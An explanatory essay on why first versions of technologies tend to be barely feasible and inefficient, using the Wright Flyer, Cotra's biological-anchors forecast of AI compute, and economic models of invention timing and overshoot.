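# Why technologies tend to be barely feasible and inefficient when first built

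## The question and its place in forecasts of AI

The first working version of a technology is usually inefficient. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has compared the efficiency of flying machines and flying animals. As part of that work, *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) estimates that the Wright Flyer, the first successful aeroplane, flew between 0.08 and 0.18 metres per kilojoule of fuel energy in 1903. At that rate, a flight of 100 kilometres, far beyond the Flyer's range, would have taken roughly 13 to 28 kilograms of petrol. A monarch butterfly can probably cover the same distance on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, though with a great deal of help from the wind, according to *Flights of wonder*, a short note on the same comparison.

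First versions of a technology might generally be barely feasible and inefficient because people build them as soon as they can. People who want a flying machine build one as soon as they can get anything off the ground, so its efficiency is close to the minimum needed to fly. If inventors in other fields behave the same way, their first versions should also be barely feasible, with most of the improvement still to come. This early-building argument does not establish how often inventors behave this way, or how far a first machine should fall short of an organism doing the same job.

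### Efficiency and three thresholds

Efficiency means useful output per unit of some resource, such as energy, mass, money, computation or data. Both the output and the resource need stating, because changing either can change which machine is more efficient. AI Impacts (2020) put the Vickers Vimy, a British bomber from the end of the First World War, at 0.025 to 0.050 metres per kilojoule, which is clearly worse than the Flyer. But the Vimy was much heavier, and if output is measured as mass times distance, it managed 0.081 to 0.25 kilogram-metres per joule against the Flyer's 0.022 to 0.061. Whether aeroplanes became more efficient in their first fifteen years or so therefore depends on the measure. Most of the butterfly's lead over the Flyer also disappears when mass is counted, because a monarch weighs about half a gram and the Flyer weighed up to 338 kilograms at take-off.

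An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a pump that uses 200 watts to do what a heart does on 2 watts is two orders of magnitude less energy-efficient.

A device reaches the physical threshold when it works at all, which for an aeroplane means lifting its own weight. It reaches the economic threshold when it is worth its cost to at least one user. The Flyer passed the physical threshold but, as a means of transport, failed the economic one. According to the figures AI Impacts used, two of its first flights covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and 852 feet in 59 seconds, which was no use to anyone who needed to travel. An inefficient device can still pass the economic threshold, because only one user has to find it worth the cost. A dialysis machine uses far more energy than a kidney, but it is well worth having for a patient whose kidneys have failed.

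Parity is the point at which a machine first matches an organism on a stated measure of performance, whatever resources it uses. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reached parity with the best human player when it beat the world champion in 1997, using far more power than a brain does. A machine can reach parity before or after it reaches the economic threshold. Dialysis machines became worth buying without matching everything a kidney does. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and never sold it.

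### From a brain to a machine

Some forecasters of AI use the human brain's computing power to estimate how much computation an AI system will need, because the brain shows that a physical system of a certain size can do human work. They call a quantity measured in organisms and applied to machines a biological anchor. To apply it, they have to guess how much worse than the brain the first comparable machine will be. The argument that technologies tend to be barely feasible and inefficient when first built bears directly on that guess.

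Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Her median estimate was 2052. That date no longer looks plausible, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed, as Scott Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). However, the way she reasoned from a brain to a machine is still the clearest example of the problem.

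These estimates use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

Cotra took her figure for the brain from her colleague Carlsmith. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. One was to count the operations a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. Another was to take a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up. He also looked for an upper bound using the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation, and briefly considered the brain's communication bandwidth.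 He put most trust in the first method, which gave a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The middle of that range comes from estimating the activity at synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If each signal is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP, the total is between 1e13 and 2e16 FLOP/s. This leaves out computation inside the neurons themselves. Because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, that would matter only if each neuron did about a thousand times as much computation as each synapse. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

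Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. In a shorter summary that Open Philanthropy published, he compares this to planning a bridge when you know of only one bridge across the river. Counting its bricks tells you how many are enough, but a better engineer might need fewer.

Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, so it covers machines with very different prices. He priced one common AI chip of the time, Nvidia's V100, at about $10,000 for 1e14 FLOP/s. At that price, the bottom of his range corresponds to a tenth of a chip, the middle to ten chips at $100,000, and the top to a thousand chips at $10 million. These figures exclude memory and the other things a working computer requires. A machine at the middle of the range might well pay for itself by doing one skilled person's work, but a machine at the top would be much less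 likely to.

### The extra order of magnitude

Cotra's central figures were 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and 1e16 for a transformative model. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained the tenfold difference as the sum of two adjustments. She subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model does not have to do everything a brain does, and added a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be that much worse than evolution's.

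Her examples of the lag were eyes and leaves. An eye has many more "megapixels" than a camera, takes up less room, and takes far less energy to make, measured by the calories that go into growing it. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but they are much more expensive to manufacture. Cotra attributed the lag to time, since eyes evolved over an enormous period, whereas a small fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a century. She also drew on a short set of comparisons between machines and organs by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

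Another line of evidence compared AI systems with animals that have similar computing power. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra judged the two about equally impressive. This comparison is hard to interpret, though at face value it suggests no penalty. In an earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at. That question has no good answer, because neither can do the other's task.

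So the figure of one order of magnitude is a judgement, and Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of it. On her account, a transformative model might have needed anywhere from a hundredth of the brain's computation to ten thousand times as much.

Errors here grow on the way to the final forecast. What limits a developer is mostly the cost of training a model, which involves running it an enormous number of times, and Cotra estimated that cost with the formula

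Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the "effective horizon", the number of subjective seconds the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size, with α at about 0.8. Cotra assumed that P rises in step with F, so a model that runs on ten times the computation also has ten times the parameters, needs about six times the data, and takes about 60 times as much computation to train. She rounded this to a hundredfold increase in training computation for each tenfold increase in the model's computation.

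She was most uncertain about the horizon. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a company might get none for years. She therefore split the calculation into three cases and added three other anchors.

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median training requirement with 2020 methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds (about 32 years), or 1e24 FLOP | about 1e27 FLOP |
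| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s; feedback after about 32 seconds | about 1e31 FLOP |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s; as many parameters as the genome has bytes (7.5e8) | about 3e33 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s; feedback after about 9 hours | about 3e34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s; feedback after about a year | about 1e38 FLOP |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | about 1e41 FLOP |

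She gave the three neural-network cases 65 per cent of the weight in her forecast, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

The lifetime row shows how much the penalty depends on the resource. A human brain uses about 1e24 FLOP to get from infancy to peak productivity, only ten times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar. Cotra raised this figure by three orders of magnitude, though she had raised the brain's running speed by only one. She did so partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. AlphaStar had trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of play, and the language model GPT-3 on about 100 lifetimes of reading. She also thought that a lifetime of learning is more like making an organ than running one, and human products fall further behind nature on manufacture than on energy use. Babies may also be born with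 useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have to acquire. She called the choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary. For evolution, she kept the median from the raw calculation but said that one could argue for lowering it.

Cotra also used the early-building argument. She thought it unlikely that a transformative model would need only as much computation as AlphaStar, or a few orders of magnitude more, because some company would then probably have trained one already, or at least have trained models with a massive economic impact. She set the probability of requirements below 1e23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30 per cent of the probability under the lifetime anchor, raising its median to about 1e28 FLOP, and about 10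 per cent under the short-horizon anchor. The inference works only if developers build a valuable technology soon after they can afford it. If they can overlook one for years, the absence of a transformative model in 2020 is much weaker evidence about how much computation it would have needed.

### Why the date matters

Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, explained in a summary of Cotra's report why forecasters need to adjust an estimate of the brain's computing power before applying it to a machine. A forecaster who took the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s as the requirement for a machine would have gotten the same answer in 1980 and 2020, because brains had not changed. But the computing power a machine needs depends on the algorithms of its day, and those had changed. Using the unadjusted figure in both years amounts to assuming that forty years of research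 on algorithms achieved nothing.

In symbols, let B be the brain's FLOP/s and M(t) the FLOP/s that a comparable machine needs with the methods of year t. Then

M(t) = B × 10^g(t)

where g(t) is the number of orders of magnitude by which that year's designs fall short, less any allowance for a machine that does not need all of the brain's abilities. B is fixed, so all the progress has to appear in g. Cotra's estimate was that g(2020) = 1, and she told Filan that it held only for a model that someone had to train in 2020. For later years she assumed that better algorithms would halve the training requirement every two to three years, which is roughly an order of magnitude per decade.

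Hans Moravec's forecast shows what can go wrong without such a term. In 1988 Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that the brain performs 1e13 FLOP/s and predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match that speed. Astral Codex Ten recounts that hardware reached his projected level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had in effect set g to zero. He also left out the compute needed for training, and a defender of Cotra's method could blame the error mostly on that.

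How machines compare with organs depends on the date, so a table from 2020 shows only how the two compared then. Alexander pointed out that solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

The gap between a technology and its natural counterpart might shrink over time because engineers in every field gain from better materials, tools and theory. Or it might shrink as the particular technology ages, because most of the refinement comes after people start to use it. The distinction matters for AI because a transformative model built in 2020 would have been the first of its kind, while a camera built that year had a century of refinement behind it. If the technology's age matters more than the calendar year, the right comparison is how far the first usable camera fell short of an eye, or the first usable solar panel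 of a leaf, rather than how far the 2020 versions did. The early-building argument predicts that the gaps were larger for the first versions.

AI may not belong with the first versions, however. By 2020, researchers had worked on neural networks for decades and companies already sold products that relied on them, so the first transformative model might benefit from much of that refinement. A forecaster therefore has to decide how new such a model would be. If first versions lag nature by two orders of magnitude more than mature ones do, treating the model as a first version raises the training requirement in Cotra's formula by a factor of about 4,000.

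## The argument step by step

How far first versions fall short depends on why they fall short at all. The early-building argument gives a reason, in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The efficiency of the best available design improves over time, in steps that are small compared with the distance it has to cover.
2. Someone builds the device soon after it becomes workable.
3. A builder can make up for low efficiency by spending more resources.
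4. So the first version lands just above minimum viable efficiency, which is the lowest efficiency at which the device can cross the threshold in question, given the most that anyone will spend on it.

Before anyone has built a device, its efficiency means the efficiency it would have if someone built it with the best methods of the day. Nobody had a working aeroplane in 1890, but engines and wings existed, and the best combination of them would have had a definite efficiency, even if too low for flight.

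Because technology improves in small steps and people build things soon after they become feasible, we should expect the first version to be close to the minimum efficiency that works. That minimum depends on how far a builder can substitute resources for efficiency. If extra resources didn't help, the first version would still be barely feasible, but it might be as efficient as an organism doing the same job, because nothing less efficient would have worked.

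A first version near the floor can be efficient even by later standards. An electric heater turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, so the first one cannot have been much less efficient than today's. To conclude that most of the improvement is still to come, we also have to assume that the best possible design is far above the floor.

Efficiency has to improve before a working device exists. This is easy if the device's parts have other uses. Engineers were making engines lighter and more powerful for trains and boats long before an engine lifted an aeroplane. But if engineers can improve a device only by building it and learning from its faults, someone has to fund versions that do not work. Until someone does, efficiency may stay below the minimum the device needs to work.

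### Resources in place of efficiency

Flight shows how extra resources can replace good design. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people would eventually have flown without the Wright brothers' insights. Once engines were a hundred times as powerful for their weight, even very simple, inefficient craft would have worked. He imagines a U-shaped one with a helicopter rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. He says some designs would still fail when scaled up. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger. But he argues that more designs work when resources are plentiful, so a builder needs less skill to find one that works.

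The simplest way to put this in symbols is

C = e × R

where C is performance, e is efficiency and R is the resources the device uses. Leonardo's machine has an e of zero, and no amount of R helps. For any other design, the minimum viable efficiency is the performance at the threshold divided by R_max, the most that anyone will spend.

At parity the machine has to match the organism's performance, which is e_bio × R_bio. If e* is the lowest efficiency at which a builder can reach parity, then e* × R_max = e_bio × R_bio, and so

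e*/e_bio = R_bio/R_max

Suppose an organ runs on 20 watts, about what a brain uses, and a builder can supply 20 kilowatts to a machine meant to do the same job. The machine can then match the organ's performance with a thousandth of its efficiency. If the machine's efficiency doubles every year, it will need 10 kilowatts after one year and 625 watts after five. It will be as efficient as the organ after about ten years, because ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024.

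For the economic threshold, R_max depends on what the output is worth. If the organ's work is worth $100 an hour and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine can draw up to 1,000 kilowatts before the electricity costs more than the work is worth. This lowers the floor to one fifty-thousandth of the organ's efficiency. The real floor would be higher because the user also has to pay for the machine, but it would be ten times lower for a user who would pay the same for a tenth of the organ's output. This is why the first buyers of an inefficient device tend to be people with an unusually valuable use for it.

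The floor can also fall if the power budget grows. Take a design that starts at a millionth of the organ's efficiency and doubles in efficiency every year. With a fixed budget of 20 kilowatts, it matches the organ's performance after ten years, at a thousandth of the organ's efficiency. If the budget also doubles every year, it does so after only five years, at about one thirty-thousandth of the organ's efficiency, and draws 640 kilowatts. A growing budget therefore makes the first version arrive earlier and less efficient, but in both cases the machine takes twenty years to become as efficient as the organ.

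The same reasoning applies to the brain and g, the number of orders of magnitude by which a comparable machine falls short of it. A developer who can run a model on 1e18 FLOP/s can match a brain of 1e15 FLOP/s once g has fallen to 3. A developer limited to 1e16 FLOP/s has to wait until g is 1, which was Cotra's estimate for 2020. The early-building argument therefore doesn't determine a single value of g for the first machine. A forecaster needs to know how g falls over time and how much developers can spend, especially on training, to find the date when they can spend enough to make up for the remaining gap.

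### When extra resources achieve less

Doubling the resources often less than doubles the performance. A ship meets more resistance the faster it goes, so the power it uses rises with roughly the cube of its speed, and an engine eight times as powerful only doubles the speed. A more general formula is

C = e × R^β

where β is 1 if performance rises in proportion to resources and less than 1 if returns diminish. For the ship, with speed as the measure of performance, β is about a third. Now e is the performance a design would give on one unit of the resource. If the machine and the organ have the same β, then e/e_bio is also how their performance would compare if both used the same amount, whatever that amount was. At parity,

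e*/e_bio = (R_bio/R_max)^β

With β = 0.5, a builder who can use a thousand times the organ's power can make up for a shortfall of only about 32 times, the square root of 1,000. With β = 1/3, the limit is 10 times. Diminishing returns therefore raise the minimum standard a design must meet to work, which delays the first version.

Diminishing returns also shorten the wait between parity and matching the organ watt for watt. At parity, the machine uses a thousand times the organ's power for the same output, whatever β is. With β = 0.5, a design that is 32 times better can do the same job on a thousandth of the power, so if e doubles every year, the wait is about five years instead of ten.

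Both formulas treat e as the same at every scale, which does not seem to be true in AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), forecasters conventionally write AI capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. They estimate A from the growth in capability that T does not explain. This is the same formula as C = e × R, with A in place of e and T in place of R. But Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. Developers who kept enlarging their training runs became more efficient by a factor in the tens of thousands, while those who worked with smaller models gained much less, at a rate closer to that of hardware improvement.

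*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case to show what this could mean. Better algorithms raise capability in proportion until A catches up with T, and after that capability stays at T² until someone adds more computation. The formula C = T × min(A, T) behaves this way. Once A reaches T, a developer with a fixed budget would gain nothing from further progress in algorithms.

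Taking logarithms of C = e × R^β gives a straight line with slope β and height log e. Ho and colleagues (2025) used a line of this kind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to relate the capabilities of AI models to the logarithm of their training computation. They assumed that better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope, but acknowledged that algorithms might change the slope instead, in which case the gains would be larger for bigger budgets. They left measuring the size of this effect to later work.

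If larger machines are more efficient, a builder who tests ideas on small ones will underestimate how well they would work with the full budget, and the first version may be closer than the builder thinks. But the ten years in the worked example would be too short, because engineers would lose some efficiency as they shrank the first machine from 20 kilowatts to 20 watts.

### Machines that carry their own engines

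A machine that plugs into a wall can use more power without having to carry anything extra. An aircraft has to lift its engine, so a bigger engine also adds to the work. Suppose level flight takes p watts for each kilogram of the whole aircraft, the engine produces k watts for each kilogram of its own mass, and everything else has a mass of m kilograms. An engine of mass E can keep the aircraft up only if k × E is at least p × (m + E), which means that

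E ≥ p × m/(k − p)

For example, let p be 20 watts per kilogram and let the frame and pilot together weigh 250 kilograms. An engine that produces 100 watts per kilogram needs a mass of about 63 kilograms. At 40 watts per kilogram it needs 250 kilograms, and at 25 it needs 1,000. At 20 watts per kilogram, no engine is big enough. Cutting the engine's power-to-weight ratio by a factor of four, from 100 to 25, makes the engine sixteen times as heavy, whereas a wall-powered machine that is a quarter as efficient just uses four times the power. The actual penalty for the aircraft is larger, because a heavier aircraft with the same wings has to fly faster to stay up, which raises p.

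So the first aircraft could not have had engines with a thousandth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for historical engines and found that people first flew around when engines matched bird muscle's ratio. The Wright Flyer's engine was close to that ratio.

The Flyer had little room for a heavier engine, but it could be very wasteful with fuel. Based on AI Impacts' estimates of its efficiency, its 852-foot flight would have used only about 35 to 75 grams of petrol. Using a hundred times as much would have added several kilograms to an aircraft of up to 338 kilograms. On a flight across an ocean, fuel would have been most of the load, so the aircraft would have needed to be much more fuel-efficient to make the trip.

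The same device can thus be just above its floor for one resource and far above it for another. Computers also differ in whether they plug in or carry their power. A data centre can draw as much power as its owner can pay for and the grid can deliver, but the computer in a small drone is limited to a power source the drone can lift.

### How far above the floor

Even if people build a device the moment it becomes workable, the last improvement will usually take it somewhat past the minimum needed to work. How far past depends on the size of the improvement. Improvements are easiest to measure on a logarithmic scale, where a step of 0.1 orders of magnitude is an improvement of about 26 per cent.

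If all the steps are equal, the floor is equally likely to be anywhere between one step and the next, so the average overshoot is half a step. With steps of 0.1 orders of magnitude, the first version is on average 0.05 orders of magnitude, or about 12 per cent, above the floor.

If the steps vary at random, the average overshoot is

E[S²]/(2E[S])

where S is the size of a step in orders of magnitude and E means the average. The square appears because large steps cover more ground. A step ten times as long as another is ten times as likely to be the one that crosses the floor, and when it does, it overshoots by ten times as much on average. So the average overshoot is more than half the average step whenever the steps differ in size.

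This is a standard result in renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with sums of random intervals. Kalimulina and Kelbert (2026) give a general version in *Uniform Lorden-type bounds for overshoot moments for standard exponential families*. The formula holds when the design starts many steps below the floor. For a design that starts closer, they cite Lorden's 1970 inequality, by which the average overshoot is at most E[S²]/E[S], twice the value the formula gives.

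A few large jumps can make a big difference. In the table below, most steps are 0.1 orders of magnitude, but some are 2 orders of magnitude (a hundredfold).

| Share of steps that are hundredfold jumps | Chance that a jump is what crosses the floor | Average overshoot in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.05 (1.1 times the floor) |
| 1 in 100 | 17 per cent | 0.21 (1.6 times the floor) |
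| 1 in 10 | 69 per cent | 0.71 (5 times the floor) |

If one step in a hundred is a jump, about five technologies in six still start within 26 per cent of the floor, but the others could start anywhere up to a hundred times above it. If one step in ten is a jump, jumps produce most first versions, and the clustering near the floor largely disappears.

Random steps on a logarithmic scale are a reasonable model of technological progress. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk of this kind, with a steady trend and random shocks, some of which raise the cost. Kalimulina and Kelbert also allow backward steps. S in the formula is then the gain from one record to the next, because only a new record can cross the floor for the first time.

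Large jumps are easy to find. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) identified episodes of substantial advance among electronic components on sale and found that 77.8 per cent of them ended within a year. However, yearly data cannot distinguish one big jump from several small ones in the same year.

Delay is a second source of overshoot. If efficiency improves by r orders of magnitude a year and someone builds the device d years after it becomes workable, the first version is about r × d orders of magnitude further above the floor. When efficiency doubles every year, a five-year delay adds 1.5 orders of magnitude, far more than any of the averages in the table. When it improves by 2 per cent a year, even a fifty-year delay raises the first version's efficiency by a factor of only 2.7. So the premise that people build promptly matters most for technologies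 that improve quickly.

Progress is also uneven in time. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found that new records in fields from superconductors to Formula 1 racing come in bursts separated by long periods of stasis. The formula for average overshoot depends on the size of steps, not their timing, so it can still hold. But a delay during a burst will add much more than r × d, and one during a period of stasis may add nothing.

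Budgets can jump too. If a government suddenly decides to spend a hundred times as much on a project, the floor drops by the same factor. An unchanged design that was just short of the old floor is then almost a hundred times better than it needs to be.

Finally, a small step on one measure can be a large step on another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, brought up the first nuclear reactor in a 2021 debate about how smoothly AI will progress. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which can split more atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in the last. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and a single starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k rises by about another 1 per cent, the reaction keeps itself going.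 A reactor can therefore have a k only just above the minimum it needs and still produce vastly more power than the best pile with a k below 1. If AI has a threshold of this kind, the first system past it could be barely feasible to build and still be far more capable than anything before it.

### Distance from the floor and distance from biology

Suppose that overshoot is always small, so that every first version lands close to its own floor. It still does not follow that first versions are all about equally far behind nature. If O is the overshoot in orders of magnitude and e_first is the efficiency of the first machine to reach parity, then

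log10(e_bio/e_first) = β × log10(R_max/R_bio) − O

The early-building argument is about O. The other term depends on how much more the builder can spend than the organism does, which varies greatly between fields.

With β = 1 and no overshoot, a developer with a 100-megawatt data centre could match a 20-watt brain at one five-millionth of its energy efficiency. A patient with an artificial heart might be able to carry batteries that supply ten times the heart's 2 watts, so the pump could be at most ten times less efficient than the heart. A flying robot the size of an insect can hardly carry more power than the insect does, so it has to be about as efficient. All three machines would be barely feasible when first built, but their efficiency would range from almost seven orders of magnitude below nature's to about equal to it.

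Using a typical lag behind nature to forecast AI therefore requires some other reason to think the lag is similar across fields. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion from December 2025, sketched one possible reason. Evolution and engineers both search through possible designs, and both are still far from the best ones. Perhaps the quality of a design depends mainly on how thorough the search has been, and not much on whether the design is for an eye or a heart. In that case the lag at any given date would be about the same in every field, provided evolution and engineers were both optimizing the thing being compared.

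The commenter thought Cotra's method was better than the alternatives but called this part a somewhat crazy argument with little evidence behind it. One way to test the argument is to repeat the comparisons for 1950 and 2000. If the lag is the same in every field at both dates, efficiency must also have improved at a similar rate in every field.

Such a common lag is compatible with early building, but it would show up when technologies are compared at the same date, rather than when their first versions are compared. Suppose machines in every field were 100,000 times worse than nature in 1950 and improved tenfold per decade. Builders who could spend 100,000 times as much as the organism would have matched it in 1950, those who could spend 1,000 times as much in 1970, and those who could spend ten times as much in 1990. In 1990, all three technologies would be ten times worse than nature,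 but their first versions would have lagged by factors of 100,000, 1,000 and 10. On these assumptions, the first usable camera's lag behind the eye would mostly reflect how much camera makers could spend, and would be a poor guide to the first transformative AI model.

A comparison of existing machines with organisms also leaves out the machines that nobody has managed to build. If the lag does vary between fields, the missing machines will tend to be in the fields where it is largest or the budget is tightest. An implant that used a hundred times the power of the organ it replaced would be useless to most patients, so if engineers are still that far behind nature on some organ, there will probably be no implant to compare with it.

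## Are technologies built as soon as they can work?

The early-building argument assumes that someone builds a device soon after it becomes workable. If nobody does, methods may keep improving in the meantime, and the first version will then exceed the minimum needed to work by a wider margin. Inventors hurry in some economic models and wait in others, and history has many examples of both.

### Racing for a prize

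In *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968), the economist Yoram Barzel explained why inventors might hurry. To use made-up numbers, suppose an invention costs $100 million to develop, no matter when it is developed, and would earn $5 million in its first year if it went on sale today. The available profit rises by 5 per cent a year because the market is growing. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, the right to all future profit is worth 20 times the current year's profit.

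| Year of invention | Profit per year at that date | Value of all later profit | Gain after the $100 million cost | The same gain in today's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $5 million | $100 million | nothing | nothing |
| 7 | $7 million | $142 million | $42 million | $21 million |
| 14 | $10 million | $201 million | $101 million | $25 million |
| 21 | $14 million | $286 million | $186 million | $23 million |

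An inventor without rivals would wait about 14 years, because until then, delaying the expense for another year saves more in interest than it loses in profit. But if the first to invent takes the whole market, a rival can invent in year 13 and take almost all of the $25 million. Another can beat that rival by inventing in year 12. Rivals keep moving the date earlier until year 0, when there is no gain left. Competition therefore leads them to invent at the first date when the invention is worth its cost.

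Barzel considered this wasteful. The legal scholar Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, explains that Barzel compared new technology to a fishery, where boats catch fish too fast because others will take any they leave. Barzel suggested granting or auctioning the exclusive right to develop each technology, so that the owner could wait without a rival developing it first.

Kitch argued that patents already work like this, because inventors can get them very early. The invention in a patent application has to work, but it doesn't have to work well. A battery must produce current, but it can be weak, unreliable and expensive. The first person to put an engine, wheels and steering together could patent the combination even if a horse-drawn carriage was still the better vehicle. Inventors competing for a patent therefore race to reach the physical threshold, and the winner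 can take longer to reach the economic one, at least until the patent expires.

In Barzel's race the loser gets nothing. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) instead studies firms that can adopt the same technology at different dates. With two firms, each tries to adopt just before the other, which pushes the first adoption earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. If the second firm can expect to make $10 million, the first adopts when it can expect to make $10 million too, which is later than the date at which it would only break even. This equality doesn't generally hold with more than two firms. If going first brings only a small advantage, the firms may not race at all, because both can do better by adopting together at a late date.

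Firms can also end up waiting for each other. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models an innovator and an imitator that pay different costs to enter a growing market. The firms either race to enter or fight a war of attrition, in which each waits in the hope that the other will enter first. A war of attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain.

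### The value of waiting

Uncertainty can make even an inventor without rivals wait. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that an investor who cannot undo a project should often wait until its benefits are well above its costs. Their working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), opens with a government considering a canal through the Everglades. The government can still build the canal later if the benefits turn out to be large, but it cannot restore the park if it builds now and they turn out to be small.

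Let V be the value of the benefits and F the cost. V drifts upwards or downwards at a rate α and also fluctuates at random, with a variance of σ² per year. The interest rate is r, and λ is the yearly risk that V suddenly drops to zero, for instance because a competitor brings out something better. For an investor who is indifferent to risk, the rule is to invest when V/F reaches n/(n − 1), where n is the positive solution of

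½σ²n(n − 1) + αn = r + λ

In one of their cases, σ² is 0.02, the interest rate is 2 per cent, and both α and λ are zero, so n is 2 and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project whose benefits only equal its cost would earn nothing if started today, but the right to start it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

The Barzel example follows the same rule. With growth of 5 per cent, interest of 10 per cent and no uncertainty, n is again 2, so the inventor without rivals waits until spending $100 million would bring profits worth $200 million. Rivals shorten the wait by raising λ. The table below keeps interest at 2 per cent and α at zero.

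| Yearly risk that a rival destroys the opportunity | Benefits needed, as a multiple of cost, if they fluctuate by about 14 per cent a year | The same, if they fluctuate by 40 per cent a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 per cent | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 per cent | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 28 per cent | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Waiting is less of a problem for the early-building argument than it may look. If a device's value is proportional to its efficiency, waiting until it is worth twice its cost adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude to the overshoot. Even the largest figure in the table adds less than 0.8. The wait may be long, since a technology that improves by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double in efficiency, but the device will still be only twice as efficient as it had to be.

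The model also assumes that the investor learns by watching. An investor can find out what oil will sell for next year without drilling a well, but often the only way to find out whether a new kind of machine works is to build one. In that case, uncertainty is a reason to start if a trial is cheap. So the case for waiting is strongest for large projects that are hard to reverse, such as a factory, and much weaker for a small prototype.

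### Simultaneous invention

If inventors race to each new possibility, several should often reach it at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, filed his patent for the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray got to the patent office. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently, and concludes that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery with only one discoverer is what needs explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). That is hard to test, because one can always say that others would have made the discovery if they hadn't heard about it first.

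Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of inventions made independently by more than one person, however long, doesn't show how common they are. For that we also need to count the inventions that only one person made. Clancy reviewed several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers register the protein structures they have solved before they publish, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Only about 0.02 per cent of successful American patent applications led to a formal dispute over who had invented first.

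The lists also define "the same invention" loosely. Ione's *Multiple Discovery* (1999) reports the criticism that, on close examination, some cases fit the label much better than others. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, shows how much the definition matters in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He started from a list of about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. For 105, or 55 per cent, someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. If only successes and near-successes count, the number falls to 72, or 38 per cent.

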